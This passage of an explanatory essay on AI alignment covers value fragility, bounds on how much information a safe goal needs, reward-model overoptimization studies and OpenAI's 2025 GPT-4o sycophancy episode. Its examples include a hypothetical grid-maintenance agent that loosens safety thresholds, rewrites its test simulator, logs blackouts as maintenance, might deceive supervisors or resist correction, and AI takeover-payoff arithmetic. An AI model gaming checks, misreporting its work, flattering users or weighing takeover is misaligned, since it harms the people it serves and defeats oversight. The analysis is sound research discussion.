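This view implies that a 0.001 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 200,000 times as much as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical, so they also consider views that cap value. If the cap applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the cap applies only to what humanity adds, a common-sense utopia might come close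 to it.

Even then, much depends on whether the view limits good and bad separately. If it does, a huge civilization can reach the limit on good things while its bad things still count against it, so spending even a small share of resources on bad things can cancel much of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a few views make a near-best future easy to reach, and they find those views implausible. But anyone who would refuse the gamble above has a strong reason to take such views seriously.

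The argument applies to human rulers as well as AI systems. A decent person and an AI system with a nearly correct goal could both lose most of the achievable value, so the size of that loss alone is not a reason to prefer the person.

### How sharing power lowers the stakes

Value fragility also affects how much an AI system would gain by taking over. If people would dislike the system's ideal future, the system would probably dislike theirs too, so each side would have a reason to fear the other gaining control. Carlsmith argues that people can reduce this conflict by credibly committing to share power and to respect some of what AI systems want.

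Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it expects a peaceful future to be worth 0.01, it gains on average from any attempt with more than a 1 percent chance of success. If people can credibly offer it a future worth 0.6, it gains on average only from an attempt with more than a 60 percent chance. People might have to give up very little to make this offer if the system could get most of what it wants from a small amount of resources.

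Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from economics. When a contract turns out to require the wrong thing, an employer may have to pay the worker to accept a new one. They suggest that people who find an error in a powerful AI system's goal may likewise have to compensate the system for accepting a correction.

Sharing power protects people less as takeover becomes easier. If an attempt were 99.9 percent certain to succeed, the same AI system would gain from it even if the peaceful future were worth 0.99. People would then be safe only if the system had its own objection to taking over.

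## A coding agent for a power grid and the information a safe goal needs

If an AI system could take over almost at will, people would have to depend on its goal, so its builders would need to know how much information about human values a safe goal must contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on that amount. Under their assumptions, a fully capable system whose goal contains less than that will, on average, produce a catastrophe.

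One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power company's grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It also rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows.

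Once the company discovered these tricks, it could lock the thresholds and the simulator, but the agent might then cut off whole districts and record the cuts as planned maintenance. Marklund and colleagues accept that builders can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing a means with an end leads to severe misalignment.

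### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The grid agent has what Marklund and colleagues call a consequentialist goal, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A deontological goal scores the agent's actions directly. For example, the company could train the agent to imitate its engineers. Loosening a safety threshold would then score badly even if it reduced outages, because the engineers would rarely do it.

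Scoring outcomes lets people ask for things they don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. But it also leaves the AI system free to use strategies nobody has considered. An imitator is less likely to surprise people, but also less likely to do anything the engineers couldn't do themselves.

This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a goal that scores outcomes can include some rules about conduct. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of its future observations, including requests, data and logs, so the goal can penalize any record in which the simulator changes. However, the company has to think of each rule before it can include it.

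### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two imaginary agents. One follows an *uninformed policy*, a way of acting that reflects no information about people's wishes or the environment. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over. On the grid, an agent taking random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues use the term *contemporary value* for the best average value such an agent can achieve, because it is roughly what people have before they use any AI.

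The other agent is extremely capable, but the goal it maximizes reflects none of this information. The goal might be a random score for each camera image, for example. A superintelligent robot with this goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be far worse than the contemporary value, so in their model the danger comes from competence.

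They count an average result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. This standard is weaker than that of Cross and colleagues, who require the worst possible outcome.

The definition allows a threshold as high as the contemporary value, which would make even a slight loss a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy therefore introduce a scale that runs from the value people would get if they never used the agent to the value of a future that can be described very simply and has nothing to do with their wishes. In the computer game Minecraft, for instance, a player might spend months building a city. Filling the map with random blocks would destroy the city but would be very unlikely to create the one the player would hate most.

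They calculate both ends of the scale for a toy world in which a marker moves around a board of 48 by 48 squares. People like one region of the board and dislike another. The top of the scale is the expected value without the agent, about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. The bottom is 0, the value of a future unrelated to people's wishes. An agent that kept the marker where it started would score 4.1, 47 percent of the way down the scale, even though nothing would be worse than it is today. Halting progress counts as a serious loss because the scale compares the agent with a future without it, much as Grace does.

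### The limit on information

Three quantities determine how much information a safe goal needs:

- *t* is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth at most 1.
- *b* is the random-goal level. It is the average value that the capable agent with the uninformed goal achieves, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
- *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

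Theorem 1 concerns an agent that fully maximizes its proxy goal. If its average performance is at least t, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(t ‖ b) ÷ a

where D(t ‖ b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here r\* is the true goal, r̂ is the proxy goal, and I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities t and b, respectively.

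Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the random-goal level is 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 3.98 bits, so the proxy must contain at least about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows where this number comes from. In this case, there are a million separate menus of possible futures, and one in every thousand futures on each menu is good. The agent will discover which menu it has, but the people who write its goal don't know this in advance. Pointing out a good future on one menu takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Being right only half the time takes about 4 bits, which is half of 10, less one bit because the mistakes can fall anywhere. Information about one menu doesn't help with the others, so the writers need to supply about 4 bits for each of the million menus.

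Changing the inputs changes the answer enormously:

| Threshold (t) | Random-goal level (b) | Highest attainability (a) | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 5 bytes |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 66 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
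| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes |

Attainability affects the requirement most. Lowering it by a factor of a thousand multiplies the requirement by a thousand, whereas the same reduction in the random-goal level only about doubles it.

Half a megabyte is about the size of a novel stored as plain text. Collecting that much information through ratings would take at least 4 million choices, because a choice between two given alternatives reveals at most one bit about what a rater wants. OpenAI's 2019 project, by comparison, used tens of thousands of judgments. But a language model can also learn about people's values from the text it reads in training. Five hundred terabytes is a billion times as much as half a megabyte, and nobody could check that much information about human values by hand. The theorem therefore supports pessimism only if attainability is extremely low.

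The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a proxy with enough information is safe, since the information may concern the wrong outcomes. And an average below the threshold doesn't mean that every case ends badly. An agent that produced an excellent future 40 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise would average 0.4 and count as catastrophic at a threshold of 0.5.

### The estimate for the grid agent

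Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes of information, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If these figures were right, specifying a safe goal would be far from feasible. The figures are illustrative and have not been measured.

The first figure seems too high for most versions of the problem. The theorem requires only enough information to pick out *some* acceptable record of the grid's future, even though a complete record might well fill a terabyte. If one record in a thousand is acceptable, about 10 bits are enough, regardless of record length. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the random-goal level would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

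Acceptable records may be that rare among all possible terabyte files, because most such files are meaningless noise. But then most of the information needed to pick out acceptable records would distinguish a grid's logs from noise, and people don't need to supply that information if the grid can't produce most of the noise.

The second figure depends on how finely people describe outcomes. Suppose the grid's computers also log 30 random coin tosses. The tosses have about a billion possible sequences, so each exact record becomes about a billion times less attainable, and the minimum in Theorem 1 becomes a billion times larger. Yet nobody cares how the coins land, and the grid is no harder to run safely.

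### Outcomes that resemble one another

The coin tosses have this absurd effect because Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one outcome is good then gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single coin toss. But real values are correlated, so someone who approves of a grid that survives a storm on Tuesday will almost certainly approve of one that survives the same storm on Wednesday.

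Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into groups, and assume that all outcomes in a group have the same value while the values of different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable group. (If chance also affects the result, it is the best probability of ending up somewhere in the group.)

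They argue that grouping similar outcomes probably won't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. They consider an extreme version of this idea in an environment without randomness, where either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. A whole group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the minimum doesn't fall.

This version of the idea fails in ordinary cases. Suppose the grid could face a billion equally likely weather histories, and each record includes the weather. Any exact record has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and Theorem 1 requires at least half a gigabyte. Suppose we then group together all the records in which the grid runs safely, whatever the weather. These records are equally attainable in advance, but they cannot all be attainable at once, because only one weather history will happen. If a capable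 agent can run the grid safely in nearly any weather, it can nearly always reach some record in the group, and the minimum in Theorem 2 falls to about 4 bits.

Pessimists can answer that the outcomes grouped under "the grid runs safely" aren't equally good, because they might include futures in which the agent has seized control of the power company to prevent anyone from interfering with the grid. Theorem 2 also assumes that everyone already knows the groups, so the 4 bits don't include the information needed to explain what "safely" means.

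One suitable group is easy to find, namely the records in which the agent does nothing and the engineers keep running the grid as they do today. The agent can almost always bring this about, and the result is about as good as the present, but the company has no reason to use an agent that does nothing. The disagreement is therefore about whether there are groups that are useful, reliably attainable and free of terrible outcomes, and whether an AI system would draw their boundaries where people do.

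### What the existing world reveals

Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain, so the agent is no more likely to be able to attain a good outcome than a bad one.

In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues give several reasons why the current state of the world carries information about people's values. People have already improved the world and will probably keep improving it. They have also evolved to want things that it provides. For example, nobody chose the amount of oxygen in the air, but people need oxygen because their ancestors evolved on a planet that had it.

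These observations weaken the earlier assumption. Engineers have spent decades installing circuit breakers and backup lines, which make safe outcomes easier to reach and some disasters harder. If good outcomes are more common among the attainable ones, a goal with little information may do better than the theorem allows. An agent could also learn from the circuit breakers that people want to avoid overloaded lines. But a capable agent could remove the breakers, so they protect less as the agent gains power.

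In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues also stop defining catastrophe by what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now consider that definition problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Instead, they use a future unrelated to people's wishes as the standard. The change doesn't affect Theorem 1, because under its assumptions every outcome has the same expected value before anyone knows the true goal, so both standards give the same average.

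### Goals that people can correct

In both theorems, people fix the proxy goal before the agent learns about its environment, so they need information about every menu the agent might face. If the agent first found out which menu it had and then asked, people would need to answer only about that menu. In the example with a million menus, the requirement would fall from about 4 million bits to about 4 bits.

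Marklund and colleagues expect updating the goal while the agent is in use to help in three ways. People can give feedback as they watch the agent act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from the environment itself what people want. They don't prove that this would prevent a catastrophe, and they recommend research on when it would.

A safe goal needs less information only if the agent asks before doing anything irreversible and describes its options honestly, and if people can tell which options are good. A grid agent that has already rewritten the simulator could show its supervisors a reassuring simulation of a dangerous plan. The agent might also resist correction, as Russell warned, so builders would have to make it treat its current goal as provisional from the start.

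### Systems that don't fully optimize

The theorems assume that the agent knows its environment and always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a sufficiently limited agent can beat the contemporary value even with a goal that contains very little information.

Developers already limit optimization to some extent. They often penalize drift from the original model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or stop training early. They usually freeze the model's parameters before people use it. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's current methods produce. But they acknowledge that a frozen model is not explicitly optimizing such an objective when people use it.

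Some researchers worry that a frozen model could still behave as if it were optimizing a goal. Suppose the power company trains its agent on the outage score and then freezes it. The agent may have learned useful habits, such as fixing bugs and testing its changes, and may simply continue with them. Or it may have learned to look for whatever reduces recorded outages, in which case it might loosen the safety thresholds the first time it gets the chance. The theorems are relevant only in the second case, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe.

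## Language models trained too hard on a learned reward

The theorems about the grid agent concern a system that maximizes its goal completely. Developers optimize language models against a reward model more gradually and can stop at any point, so researchers can track the quality of a model's answers as optimization gets stronger. In many experiments, quality improves at first and then gets worse while the reward model's score keeps rising.

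### From human choices to a score

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number, and adjust it until the numbers predict people's choices. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent. A lead of 1 point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points makes it 88 percent.

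The reward model is trained on people's choices without the reasons for them. If people prefer longer answers because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

Developers can optimize against the score in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, and a larger n means stronger optimization. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program changes the model to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers.

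Researchers often measure the amount of optimization by the model's average drift (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. This is 1.4 for choosing the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout an experiment would require an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy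 and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers published the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
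| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy rated the right answer highest out of 10, but out of 100 it rated a wrong answer much higher. Scores for a single question jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

The gold model makes mistakes too, which is a weakness of the method. In the last row, it rated the pothole answer above the correct one. The experiment measures how far a small model's judgments depart from a large model's under optimization. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure any further gap between the judgments people give and what they actually want.

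### How far the score falls

Two formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of drift, and let α and β be constants that depend on the reward model:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The original model's average score is 0, so a positive score is an improvement. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast errors in the proxy cancel the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula that only fits existing data.

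Gao and colleagues describe a fall from the peak, and they don't claim that the optimized answers ended up worse than the original model's. Their formulas imply that this would happen if someone optimized for long enough. The share of the peak improvement that would remain is as follows:

| Drift, compared with drift at the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
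| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Someone who overshoots the peak by a factor of two therefore keeps most of the improvement. Losing all of it is hard with best-of-n sampling. If the score peaked when the program chose from 100 answers, it would return to zero only at about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can erase the improvement more easily. Without a penalty, drift grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so reaching the point where the improvement is gone, at 7.4 times the drift at the peak, takes only about 2.7 times as many steps.

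Both formulas eventually fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues write of an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. This extrapolates far beyond anything they measured. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so the gold model's score for them has a minimum, which limits the loss. The extrapolation could also be too optimistic. The researchers warn that their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and that the pattern may not hold for models that are.

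Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β shrank smoothly as size increased. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a drift of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

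The larger language model didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes more than the smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring, though the researchers compared only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same drift, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers also found that penalizing drift had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

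### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Random mistakes can't explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and that the true values and errors each follow a bell curve. A high proxy score then reflects both quality and luck, in proportion to their variances. If the variance of true value is 3 and the variance of the error is 1, each 4-point rise in proxy score brings a 3-point rise in true value on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but raising it further still improves the answers on average.

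Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better among ordinary ones, so the reward model learns that length is good. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the reward model has seen, and beyond some point extra length makes an answer worse. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

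### Errors with heavy and light tails

How bad this can get depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. Adult height has a *light tail*, because the chance of a height far above average falls off very quickly, while personal wealth has a *heavy tail*, because a few people have thousands of times the average. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

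*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy's scores have a heavy tail, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average score while barely drifting from its original behavior. It can do this by giving ordinary answers nearly all the time and occasionally giving one that the proxy vastly overrates.

To raise its average score by at least 10 points with answers that the proxy overrates by t points or more, a model needs to give such answers in 10/t of cases. The original model's chance of giving one is 1 in t³ in the heavy-tailed case below and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

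| Smallest error in the overrated answers (t) | How often the model gives them | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward's errors have a heavy tail, the model can reduce its drift to almost nothing by using rarer and more extreme errors. If the tail is light, such errors are so improbable that using them always requires about the same amount of drift. The overrated answers can be too rare for random tests to find, like the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof.

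Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among answers whose proxy score is above some threshold. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of these answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a huge score comes from a huge error much more often than from excellent quality. If independent errors instead have a sufficiently light tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

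The bad case, called "catastrophic Goodhart", is much milder than a catastrophe in Cross and colleagues' sense. The optimized model does no better than the original, so people miss the improvement they hoped for but are no worse off than they are today.

By the same mathematics, a model can drift very little and still do great harm on average if the harm from a single answer also has a heavy tail. One example could be a system that nearly always gives good advice but once in a million times gives an attacker working plans for a weapon. Whether an optimizer would find such an answer depends on whether the proxy overrates it.

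### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 passages by an ordinary chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, but an outlier made Starling's scores for the random sequences ambiguous.

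The researchers also used a search program to look for text that Starling would overrate. If a chat model used the best text the program found in 1 percent of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 and its drift would be more than 13. The text would be a poor choice for an optimizer, because choosing the best of several ordinary answers would raise the reward far more for the same drift.

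This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models don't have the most dangerous kind of error. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured the tail of the scores and had to infer the tail of the errors. There are also more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of the length they studied, and a better search might find an extreme one. Future systems may also be trained on different kinds of reward. A trading program, for example, would naturally be rewarded for profit, and financial returns have heavy tails. Its developers could cap the reward, but the program would then be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

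Light tails and independent errors should let true value keep growing, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors aren't independent, since the features that make a reward model overrate an answer, such as excessive length, may also make the answer worse. Other possibilities they mention are that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the public ones too.

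An example from the same paper shows how much it matters whether a proxy's errors are independent of true value. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right and makes random errors only on ordinary ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have a light tail. But the highest scores still go mostly to ordinary answers that the proxy happens to overrate, because it never overrates excellent ones. True value therefore stops growing, however strongly a system optimizes the proxy.

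So measuring the tail isn't enough to tell whether more optimization is safe. Developers also need to know what the overrated answers have in common. Quality can fall below its starting level only if those answers are worse than average.

### Whether harm is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from related mathematics. They compare the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal and distinguish three regimes:

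| Regime | What happens under very strong optimization |
|---|---|
| Benign | The proxy remains a useful guide, and optimizing it still helps |
| Weak | The correlation between proxy and true goal shrinks to zero, and further optimization is useless |
| Strong | The correlation becomes negative, and further optimization does harm |

The benign regime applies when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the weak regime applies, and then the strong one. In the worst version of the strong regime, true value falls without limit.

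Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences are complicated and a proxy leaves many aspects of them unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. They also argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and developers use proxies because they don't have one. They therefore want developers to limit how strongly they optimize such systems, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

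The claim about the default is the weakest part of this argument. Mathematicians have proved the results about tails only for particular families of distributions, as they note themselves. An error that can grow in many directions doesn't necessarily have a heavier tail than the goal, and the limited evidence from public reward models points towards light tails.

Their argument about the breaking point is stronger, but it matters most when mistakes are irreversible. Developers can ask people to rate a sample of answers during training and go back to an earlier version once the ratings fall, all without a formula for human preferences. This works for a chatbot whose answers gradually get longer and vaguer, but it wouldn't work if the first sign of trouble were a disaster, or if the raters shared the reward model's mistake.

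The curve can also take other shapes. According to an analysis summarized in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, *best-of-n* sampling and similar methods can produce steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement. Which of these occurs depends on whether optimization favors the behavior that the proxy gets wrong, not just on whether the proxy is imperfect.

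### Newer models and other kinds of reward

Gao and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation, which are tiny or outdated by today's standards. Later work has found the same pattern in newer models and with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true value. The problem therefore persists without a reward model, because the choices themselves act as a proxy.

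Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far developers should optimize when they have a given amount of data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the improvement can't be much larger than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

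Here σ is how much true quality varies between answers, K is drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p measures how well comparisons about some prompts carry over to others.

Suppose p is 1. With 1,000 comparisons, log(pM) is about 6.9, so drift beyond 6.9 brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimization. With a million comparisons, the useful drift doubles to 13.8, but the largest possible improvement grows by only 41 percent. Doubling the largest possible improvement from its level at 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

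The experiments matched this prediction of sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reachable with each proxy. With the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks. A formula using log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the gold model's verdicts. They didn't test it with human judges or by training a language model on the proxies.

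In the paper's mathematical model, the improvement need not fall. A reward model that rated each answer at exactly the quality the data justified would give unfamiliar answers an average rating, so optimization would not favor them. This suggests the fall comes from reward models that are overconfident about answers for which they have little data, rather than from limited data alone.

Developers increasingly replace the learned reward model with a language model that checks answers against a list of criteria, such as clear language. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes this way on medical and scientific questions. A cheap model judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both the cheap model and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, judged the same answers to a separate set of questions.

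On the medical questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The decline on scientific questions was much steeper. The stronger judge's scores were as follows:

| Size of the trained model | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
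|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

The largest model kept 90 percent of its peak score in medicine and 75 percent in science, the largest share of any model in both subjects. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger model didn't do worse under the same imperfect reward. But the largest model's science score was about 46 percent at step 600 and still falling.

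Yang and colleagues suspect that the models learned superficial tricks. For example, a model that begins every answer with bullet points may be judged well organized, whatever the bullet points contain. To make such tricks less effective, the researchers ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step. When they left out about half the criteria, the largest model's science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias wouldn't make its scores fall while the other judge's rose, but a bias towards certain styles of answer might.

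Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent to answer questions by searching. The agent's reward included separate points for searching a lot, giving citations that looked well grounded and using the right format. The agent earned these points while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

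A bad reward doesn't always make results worse. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about charts but rewarded it only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the original level, and its accuracy, which people cared about most, rose to 1.1 times. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply here because formatting answers correctly does little to make them less accurate. The researchers also found that training on other easily exploited rewards created new failures.

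Across these experiments, strong optimization usually reversed part of the improvement from moderate optimization. In the clearest results, performance rose above the original model's and then fell from that peak. These results give much less support to the claim that a slightly wrong reward makes a language model worse than it was before training.

### GPT-4o and the value of a thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version treated users worse than the old one did, flattering them and agreeing with them far too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it.

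Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Bloomberg reported, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had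 been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could have such an effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.7, while on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they score 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, 0.98 to 0.97. If the weight is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.06 to 1.04. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said how far the new version drifted from the old one, so nobody outside the company can say how small the error was.

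OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed the model's behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback. People press a button right after reading an answer, when praise feels pleasant and bad advice hasn't yet had consequences. The company wanted an assistant that served people well over time, but this new signal recorded almost nothing about that, although the full set of signals covered much more.

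### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

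That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. Testing a model against the same proxy used to train it can't reveal an error in that proxy. If users rate flattery too highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and score better on a test that counts those ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its good measurements and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

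The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What limited the damage

Optimists can reasonably treat this episode as evidence for their view. OpenAI trained a widely used model on a goal that was wrong in one respect, and the model still answered questions much as before, but with a bad personality. The company discovered the problem within days and restored the previous version, and the model did nothing to prevent this.

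But the harm was widespread, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something seriously harmful, that would have been 500 people. Everyone also received the same error at once because they were all using the same model, whereas each clerk at Wells Fargo could decide whether to cheat.

The episode also shows that a small error under moderate optimization can leave people worse off than before, which the laboratory experiments don't clearly show. Ordinary users went from a better model to a worse one. The loss was temporary because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice. The error also favored behavior that users tended to reward, so slightly subtler flattery might have brought OpenAI better ratings and few complaints.

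## Language models' grasp of human concepts

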